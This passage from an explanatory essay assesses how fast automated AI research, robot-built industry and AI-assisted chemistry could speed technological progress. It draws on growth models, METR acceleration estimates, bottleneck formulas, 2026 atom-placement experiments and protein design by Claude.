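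The ratio λ ÷ β is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, so it has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Forethought used an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 18 months if AI did all the research, these returns lasted and nothing else slowed progress.

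The need to run experiments may well be another obstacle, because AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to think. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. Nobody outside the companies has enough data to know whether they must. Small experiments sometimes predict what will work at full scale, and better research might make those predictions more reliable.

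Growth can also be faster than exponential without an asymptote. Ord's example is:

rate of increase of A = kA log A

A then squares at regular intervals, say from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. It eventually overtakes any exponential but remains finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the community grew. Kurzweil preferred this equation to those with an asymptote because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

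### Why generation time matters

These equations treat progress as continuous, but AI improves in steps. Someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time.

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar series in 1985, in which AIs doing research double the speed of computers and so think twice as fast in the next round. Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months.

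| Generation | Length with no floor | Total time | Length with a three-month floor | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 18 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 21 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 22.5 months | 3 months | 24 months |
| 5 | About 3 weeks | 23.25 months | 3 months | 27 months |
| 10 | About 17 hours | Just under 24 months | 3 months | 42 months |

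The floor reduces the number of generations that fit into 24 months from infinitely many to four, which removes the asymptote. This would be true even if each generation were a million times better than the last, because a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to have a finite total and capability to rise without limit. Generation times can shrink towards zero without having a finite total. For example, generations of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 divided by the number of the generation) eventually add up to more than any number of months. If the total is finite, adding even a single point to A in each generation would be enough to produce an asymptote.

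Replacing a leading model realistically takes at least about three months today, because training one takes roughly that long. Developers can improve a trained model much faster, and AI can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds. Ord expects these quick loops of improvement to run out if the model itself stays the same. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, by contrast, could take decades.

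Growth could still be extremely fast with a minimum generation length. If each generation doubled A, three-month generations would multiply it by 16 every year and by about a million in five years. Ord thinks an explosion might begin with exponential growth at a human pace, speed up as AI shortens the generations, become exponential again at a much faster rate once they can get no shorter, and finally level off. In the worked example, it takes 18 months to reach the first three-month generation, and people would then have three months between one model and the next. Yudkowsky's fraction of a second would require a program that could transform itself without a training run.

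We cannot tell from short-term records which kind of growth is under way. Ord points out that if AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach an asymptote.

### How much research AI can do by itself

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

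A model could have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely intelligent. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. A model that never made a mistake on this kind of task would have an infinite horizon, but it might still be poor at other kinds of work.

Models have done poorly on some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

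AI's judgement is improving in at least some parts of research. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, tested how well Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

AI already does much of the work inside the leading companies. Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. People still did the rest or supervised it closely, and that remaining work may include the hardest parts.

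OpenAI's agents are much better at some parts of AI research than others. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October 2026 they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring a training run but only 25% of attempts at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. METR's best models succeed about half the time on 27-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents succeed slightly less often on tasks about a ninth as long. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but real research is evidently messier than a test with checkable answers. Naam is right that people should not read METR's horizon as the length of project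 they can hand over to AI. But OpenAI's agents are also improving quickly, so messiness seems to delay automation more than it prevents it.

### How much faster research is going

A company could automate a quarter of its research without going much faster, if the other three-quarters limit its speed. How quickly the models improve is therefore a better measure than the share of research that is automated.

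METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to answer this question. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, which is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

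METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speed-up may also be smaller across the industry. METR's estimate of it fell to 1.4 times when models from all developers were included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

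Researchers' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this meant each researcher's effective output had at least doubled, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

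OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents raise output per person by about two-thirds. That is much closer to METR's estimate than to the polls.

The estimates differ so much because coding is only part of research. If AI made half of a project instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, the project would go only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to remove 90% of the project's total time, including time spent waiting for experiments and training runs.

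An explosion requires faster progress to produce AI that speeds up research again, by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of the work. If the pace doubled only once, progress would continue as before with half the delay between improvements, much as Hanson said of cheaper calculation. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could soon change.

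### When AI might take over the research

Forecasts of full automation depend heavily on how long recent trends last. Chan and colleagues extend some of these trends and find that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028.

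Some observers expect it sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. Thezvi also recalled that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast was too cautious if METR is right about Anthropic. But extending a trend from partial to full automation assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones, and OpenAI's uneven success rates are a reason to doubt that.

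People could also slow the process deliberately. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, and lists enforced pauses and limits on monthly gains among the possible restrictions. A mandatory pause would act like any other minimum on generation time. If each generation doubled capability, requiring at least six months between generations would limit growth to fourfold a year, compared with sixteenfold for three-month generations.

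## How quickly would abundant machine thinking produce other technologies?

Abundant machine thinking could produce new mathematics and software within months. Most physical technologies would probably take years, because people or robots would still have to run experiments and build equipment. If thinking takes up about 60% of a thirty-year research programme, AI might shorten the programme to between four and twelve years, a gap long enough to count as a stage.

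Estimates of the speed-up differ enormously, mainly because people disagree about how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else.

### A century of research in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. This period would begin soon after AI systems together matched the research effort of all human researchers.

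In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the world to run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

The estimate of the research needed for a century of progress in a decade uses the same economic model as theories of the intelligence explosion. It sets λ, which allows for duplicated work, at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast. It sets β, which allows for ideas getting harder to find, at 2.4, based on data from Bloom and colleagues. Making progress ten times faster then requires research effort to jump about 22-fold at the start. Effort also has to grow by 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty, which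 is another 29-fold over the decade, for a total increase of roughly 600-fold.

Their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. In this scenario, companies can no longer enlarge their training runs and AI doesn't set off a feedback loop in software, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in ten years. In the model, that growth produces more than three hundred years of progress.

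Research also needs laboratories, equipment and physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for these with a further equation:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

C is thinking and P is everything physical. The 70% comes from the share of research spending that goes on staff. To be cautious, the paper raises the increase in thinking required for a century of progress to 10,000-fold. The increase in the conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger than that.

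This equation assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If P never grew and C rose ten-million-fold, research effort would still rise about 80,000-fold. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another, is 1 here. If it were 0.5, with the same weights, the same increase in thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give good reasons to expect more than that. Companies would build more laboratories, and AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Overall progress also doesn't depend on the slowest field, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even while particle physicists waited for a new accelerator. But they concede in a footnote that if extra researchers soon run out of useful work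 to do in parallel, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

### Mathematics went first

MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted that AI would speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. The results of autumn 2026 fit this prediction very well.

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time computers need to solve a standard logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In early December,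 Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, in a five-page paper.

Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so the results are strong evidence that more and better thinking can produce in weeks what people could not in decades.

Computers could also check many of the answers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof checked by the program Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with proof code of this kind. At a week per paper, one expert would need nearly eight years to check the other 400 or so.

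*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification, rather than the cost of automation, is the bottleneck on growth. This bottleneck is easiest to remove in mathematics, where software such as Lean can check proofs. To check a new material or medicine, someone has to make it and see what it does.

Better mathematics may speed up physical research indirectly. In November, OpenAI released a proof that two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in time that grows as about n^2.25, down from about n^2.37 for the best earlier methods. Scientists constantly multiply matrices in simulations. But earlier record-setting methods saved time only for matrices too large to be practical, so the proof does not yet mean faster simulations of molecules.

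### What thinking has to wait for

Max More set out the basic objection in 1998. A superfast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and slower machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He made an exception for a world where advanced nanotechnology and robotics already existed, since physical changes could then happen much faster. On the staged view, nanotechnology comes later, so the exception would not apply to the first stage.

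Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in an October 2024 essay that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He listed five things that limit those returns:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and equipment takes time to work.
- **Missing data.** Cleverer particle physicists cannot do much without more data from accelerators.
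- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- **People.** Laws, habits and the need for consent restrict what anyone can do.
- **The laws of physics.** No signal travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei thought these limits would be most restrictive at first, and that intelligence would gradually get around all of them except the laws of physics.

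A simple formula shows how much the waiting matters:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes ten years, thinking takes up 60% of that time, and AI makes the thinking 100 times faster. The six years of thinking shrink to about three weeks, but the four years of other work remain. The project now takes about 4.1 years, so it goes only about 2.5 times as fast.

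| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 years | 7.0 years | 7 years |
| 60% | 4.6 years | 4.1 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1 year |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |

Each entry is the new length of a ten-year project. Once thinking is ten times faster, further speedups barely shorten the project unless thinking was nearly all of the original work. This is why a superintelligence could transform mathematics very quickly but still have to wait years for a result in biology.

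The formula treats the time spent waiting on experiments as fixed, which is too pessimistic. A better scientist needs fewer experiments, so more thinking can reduce that time as well as speed up the rest of the work.

### Weak links

Economists have built this trade-off into their models. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who also measured the burden of knowledge, describes research as a set of tasks divided between machines and people. In his model, AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, his equation reduces to the formula for speed-up, with money in place of time.

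His model also gives an answer to Amodei's question. A small improvement in machine intelligence speeds up research in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. If machines account for 20% of the budget, making them 10% better speeds up progress by about 2%. As machines improve, a laboratory can spend less on them and more on the tasks that hold it back, so each further improvement helps less.

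*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a limit on what AI can do for research while some tasks still need people, even with unlimited computing power:

largest possible speed-up = (1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if tasks cannot replace one another (σ = 0) | Limit if they partly can (σ = 0.5) |
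|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times | About 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Automating the last few tasks makes a very large difference. Raising the share of tasks AI does from 60% to 90% has a far larger effect than any improvement in the tasks it already does.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to the whole economy in 2017. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their work, AI that generates ideas could in principle produce a singularity in economic growth, but sectors that are hard to improve would hold growth back.

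In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much weak links would limit the gains from AI. With their preferred elasticity of substitution of 0.3, making AI infinitely productive at a third of the economy, roughly the share they assume for work done at a computer, would raise output by less than a fifth. Output would rise by half at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75.

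In their simulations of future growth, average incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the old trend if automation continues as it has across American business. If machines instead improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

These forecasts rest on weak measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how quickly businesses had automated their tasks. They found that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum would fall to 0.1. The evidence supports the general point about weak links much better than it supports any particular date.

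Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reached a very different forecast in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a model in which each field of research helps the others. In their simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other fields produces a singularity within six years. They agree that bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones expects the large gains to come late because the vast majority of weak links have to be removed first. The two positions are compatible and differ mainly on how long the last tasks will take to automate.

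Economic growth is also a poor guide to when a particular invention will appear. A laboratory could build the first molecular assembler in a year when the economy grew by 2%. When each technology arrives depends on the slowest step in developing it, and some of those steps are easier to shorten than others.

### Which waiting can research avoid?

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times. More engineers help only if they can work on different parts of the job at once.

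Running tests at the same time instead of in sequence can require many more of them. Suppose a chemist has to make four choices in turn, with ten options for each, and every test takes six months. Testing all ten options for one choice together before moving to the next takes 40 tests and two years. Testing every combination at the start takes only six months but requires 10,000 tests. An AI that could rule out 99% of the combinations in advance would reduce that to 100 tests, and the work would still take six months.

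Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that helps people or machines divide up research in this way. Examples include software that coordinates teams of AI agents and an accurate simulator of a factory's production line. Most growth models leave it out and assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. If these tools improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, a slower explosion could still happen, or progress might settle at a faster but steady rate. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied which of these is likely.

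Simulation can remove the wait for experiments where people understand a system well enough, as with computer chips, or have enough data about it, as with protein shapes. In a field with little data, people have to run many slow experiments before simulation can replace later ones.

Robot laboratories help most when each experiment is short. In 2025, a group at North Carolina State University reported an automated chemistry laboratory that collected at least ten times as much data as earlier ones. It measured reactions continuously as chemicals flowed through it, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed an automated laboratory through more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, cutting the cost of production by 40%.

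Reactions like these take hours at most, so a robot can use one day's results to plan the next day's experiments. A robot can also prepare more samples to test whether a mouse will live longer or whether a material will crack after five years of use, but the results will take as long as they would in a lab run by people.

We can estimate the combined effect by dividing the ten-year project further. Suppose thinking takes six years, preparing and running experiments takes two, and waiting for things to grow, react or wear out takes the other two.

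| What changes | Length of the project |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years |
| Thinking becomes 100 times faster | 4.1 years |
| Robots also do the practical work 10 times faster | 2.3 years |
| Simulation and parallel tests also remove half of the waiting | 1.3 years |

For a thirty-year programme, the last three figures become about 12, 7 and 4 years. The shares are only illustrative, but the result doesn't depend much on how intelligent the AI is. Even if thinking were instant, the shortest version of the ten-year project would take 1.2 years.

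### Factories that build factories

Researchers also need equipment to build their inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the surge in technology to bring an "industrial explosion", in which AI-controlled robots build factories that make more robots. Today, extra machines are of little use without extra workers to run them. If robots could do the work, industry could keep doubling until it ran short of natural resources.

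Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output about once a year. The estimate is based on American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Growth this fast requires AI that can do any work people do, but no new science. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

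Growth would be slower at first because the robots and automated factories do not exist yet. Binder's simulations suggest that if such AI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. So even with rapid industrial growth, several years would pass between capable AI and abundant machines.

Binder also has a good answer to the weak-link models. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do that one. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, infinitely automating 95% of tasks would raise output less than fourfold, but that calculation doesn't move the freed workers to the remaining tasks. Binder's assumption that they move is more realistic over several years, if people can learn the remaining work. Moving workers would relieve a labor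 shortage, but it wouldn't speed up an experiment that takes a fixed time.

The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of growth and found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research might not.

Davidson and Hadshar divided the industrial explosion into phases in a 2025 paper. In the first, AI would direct human workers. They guessed that this could raise output about tenfold by making workers more productive, moving more people into physical jobs and organising companies better. In the second, robots would build more robots. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* lists atomically precise manufacturing, which is very close to molecular nanotechnology, as the third phase, and discusses whether the physical economy could eventually double every week.

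This view adds a stage to the sequence. AI comes first, then ordinary robots and factories, and finally nanotechnology. The robots and factories could also shorten the time between AI and nanotechnology by making laboratory equipment cheap and plentiful.

Living things are the best evidence that very fast doubling is physically possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, despite having brains, digestion and moving parts. But evolution took billions of years to produce the fly, so the fly's growth rate is weak evidence of how soon people or AI could design a machine to match it.

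### From the laboratory to ordinary life

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest steps to come after invention. On their site AI as Normal Technology, they argue that better AI affects society through a long chain of causes. In their view, benefits and risks appear when people deploy a technology, and most of the limits on AI lie outside AI itself. They think this would remain true even if AI learned to improve itself.

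In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cited estimates that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Slow adoption can also hold back invention, because some systems improve only through use. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to learn on real roads.

Adoption has since been much faster in some places. Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. But software is the easiest case, since a company can install a new program in an afternoon and go back to the old one if it fails. A factory or hospital also has to change its buildings, training and legal responsibilities.

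Competition would push people to move faster. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring one, and that a country that refused them would fall behind countries that accepted them. This is plausible for industry but less persuasive for technologies that people put into their bodies, because patients and regulators have their own reasons to be careful.

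Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about how long a technology takes to change ordinary life. The delays they describe would add little to the wait for a first working version, but they could easily add a decade to the wait for widespread use. Institutions need some minimum time to act, even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the FDA held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their main trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

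## Is AI bringing molecular nanotechnology closer?

AI is bringing molecular nanotechnology closer, but so far mainly by helping people design proteins. AI contributed very little to the most precise chemical construction of 2026, in which carbon atoms were placed two at a time. Nobody has built a molecular machine that can make useful products to order.

The staged view depends on design complexity being the obstacle to molecular nanotechnology, since that is what the first stage would overcome. As of December 2026, the immediate obstacles are mostly physical, such as slow instruments, unreliable probe tips and soft materials. Better thinking can help with these too, but someone still has to build and test each improvement. Complexity would matter much more once the tools could build something complicated.

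### What a molecular factory would have to do

Manufacturers make today's nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes, in bulk, without choosing where each atom goes. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that reviewed the field, does not count nanotubes, folded DNA or atom-moving microscopes as molecular manufacturing, because none of them can build large objects to a programmed design. It lists the targets that Drexler set for a molecular factory in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, including these:

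- The machinery positions reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom.
- Each device performs more than a million operations a second.
- The factory assembles a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.
- A production system can double its own equipment in the same time.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation added one atom, about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices would have to work side by side to finish in time. People could not make that many devices one by one, so molecular machines would have to make most of them.

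### Placing atoms with a probe

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current between them. The current changes so steeply with distance that the microscope can reveal single atoms. The tip can also drag atoms into position, and IBM researchers used one to spell "IBM" in xenon atoms. But a molecular factory would also need to build upwards from the surface and join atoms with strong bonds.

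*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes a method from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, that reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunneling microscope. Specially made molecules stand on a surface, and a flat silicon chip comes down towards them. The molecules act as probes that image the chip and as tools that add atoms to it or remove them. The researchers used one to pull a single hydrogen atom off the chip by movement, without applying a voltage.

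By May 2026 the company was building with carbon. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used tools that each carried two carbon atoms. When the chip touched a tool and drew back, the pair stayed on the chip. The researchers arranged nine pairs in an X and, in other experiments, added a second pair to the first to make a four-atom chain. They worked at four degrees above absolute zero, where the structures lasted for days or longer.

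Building two of these chains side by side took four steps, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. All four would succeed in about 70% of attempts. At 93% per step, a hundred steps in a row would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts, so building larger structures will require fewer errors or a way to repair them.

The paper doesn't report a speed, but the researchers had to take a new image after every small movement of the chip. If one probe placed a pair of atoms every minute, it would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ years to build a kilogram of carbon, which is billions of times the age of the universe.

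People need probes that are much faster, make far fewer mistakes and can work in enormous numbers. Design complexity is not yet the problem, since an X made of 18 atoms is easy to design.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the difficulties were fundamental. He argued in 2001 that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine would need many "fingers" to control them. Fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often bond to a finger and not come off.

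Drexler and Smalley debated whether molecular assemblers could work in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler argued that an assembler would not need a finger for every atom and would only have to bring a reactive molecule to the right place, as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines) do. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, which rules out making many useful materials. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes and would guide the molecules mechanically.

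The 2026 experiments support Drexler's narrow claim that this kind of chemistry is possible. Carbon pairs usually bonded where the researchers aimed them, in a vacuum and without extra manipulator fingers.

Stickiness was a problem, though. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed the same kind of tool onto bare silicon. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned it to remove silicon on purpose, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon so that the tool would hold its carbon pair more tightly. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and the researchers used it to take out about ten atoms in an L shape.

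Chemists can therefore get around stickiness by choosing which bond breaks first, at least in this reaction. A factory would need many different reactions, and nobody knows how many of them will work. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing would be feasible only with a limited range of materials. A report by the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speeds and error rates such factories would eventually reach.

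### AI at the microscope

Blue and colleagues mention machine learning as a way to compare images, and they used Microsoft Copilot to get feedback on a draft, but they do not credit AI with any of the chemistry. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who co-wrote the paper, were working on Drexler's ideas in the 1990s. These facts are evidence against the strict causal claim, at least for the first steps towards molecular manufacturing.

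Automated atom-moving is also older than modern AI. A microscope assembled flawless structures by itself more than a decade ago, according to *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, a review from Moriarty's group (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026). Another group soon built an atomic memory with many thousands of automated moves.

AI adds the ability to learn better movements by trial and error. It has learned to lift molecules out of a layer one at a time and to position single silver atoms. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system that finds carbon monoxide molecules on copper, assigns each one a destination and adjusts how the tip moves it there. The system lets researchers build larger patterns with much less work.

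The tip itself is still hard to control, because nobody can directly see the atoms at its end while it is working. Alonso Perez and colleagues show a tip that looked mangled under an electron microscope but had moved caesium atoms very precisely. A single atom that sticks out slightly further than the rest can account for nearly all of the tip's effect. When the group tried to deposit copper atoms from a tip one by one, a clump often followed the first atom.

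Preparing a good microscope tip can take an expert hours. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to do it and then let them work alone. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol repaired a deliberately damaged tip in 71 minutes. Another, running Claude Opus 5, took 116 minutes on a microscope whose positioning motor had jammed. In that run, one voltage pulse made the tip worse and a second, identical pulse sharpened it.

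The agents did less well when there was a problem they did not know about. In one run, the researchers secretly fitted a bent tip. The agent noticed a persistent problem but never worked out the cause, and a human expert who took over could not get a good image either. In another run, the agent spent 222 minutes without finding a clean patch of surface. A person then turned the sample holder by hand, and the agent finished in 29 minutes. A more intelligent agent might have realised sooner what was needed, but it still could not have turned the holder.

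### Folding DNA

DNA lets people build trillions of objects at once. Its four letters pair in a fixed way, so chemists can choose strands that stick together at planned places. Paul Rothemund introduced the best-known method, DNA origami, in 2006. About 200 short strands fold one long strand of about 7,000 letters into a shape roughly 100 nanometres across. Researchers have since made boxes with lids that open, and in 2018 a group in Munich reported a tiny arm that electric fields could swing round.

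The shapes have many small defects. Strauss and colleagues found in 2018 that a given short strand was present in 48% to 95% of copies of a structure, and that strands at the edges were missing most often.

Folded DNA structures are comparatively easy to design because DNA's pairing rules are simple, and ordinary software could work out the strands for many shapes long before general-purpose AI. The main obstacle is that folded DNA is far too flexible to hold a reactive molecule steady to within 0.1 nanometres, though it could serve as a frame for stiffer parts.

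Drexler has long favoured building machines from soft materials such as DNA and protein, then using them to build harder ones. The physicist Richard Jones agreed that soft materials were more promising than probes, but doubted that soft machines would lead to hard ones. Moriarty preferred probes.

### Designing proteins to order

Complexity was a serious obstacle in protein design, and AI has removed much of that obstacle. A designer has to choose a three-dimensional shape and then find a chain of amino acids that will fold into it. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, and no simple pairing rule identifies the right ones.

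Researchers often test protein design methods by designing binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target. Early projects tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that specialised AI models reduced this to tens or hundreds. But people still had to decide where the binder should attach, run several complicated programs and choose which designs to make.

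Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, gave those jobs to two Claude models, along with a 16,000-word guide and a list of targets. The models installed the specialised programs themselves and worked for 24 to 48 hours without human help on any design decision. Outside laboratories then made the proteins and found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable results. For RBX1, a target in a recent open design competition, Claude's best design bound about 12 times as tightly as the winning entry.

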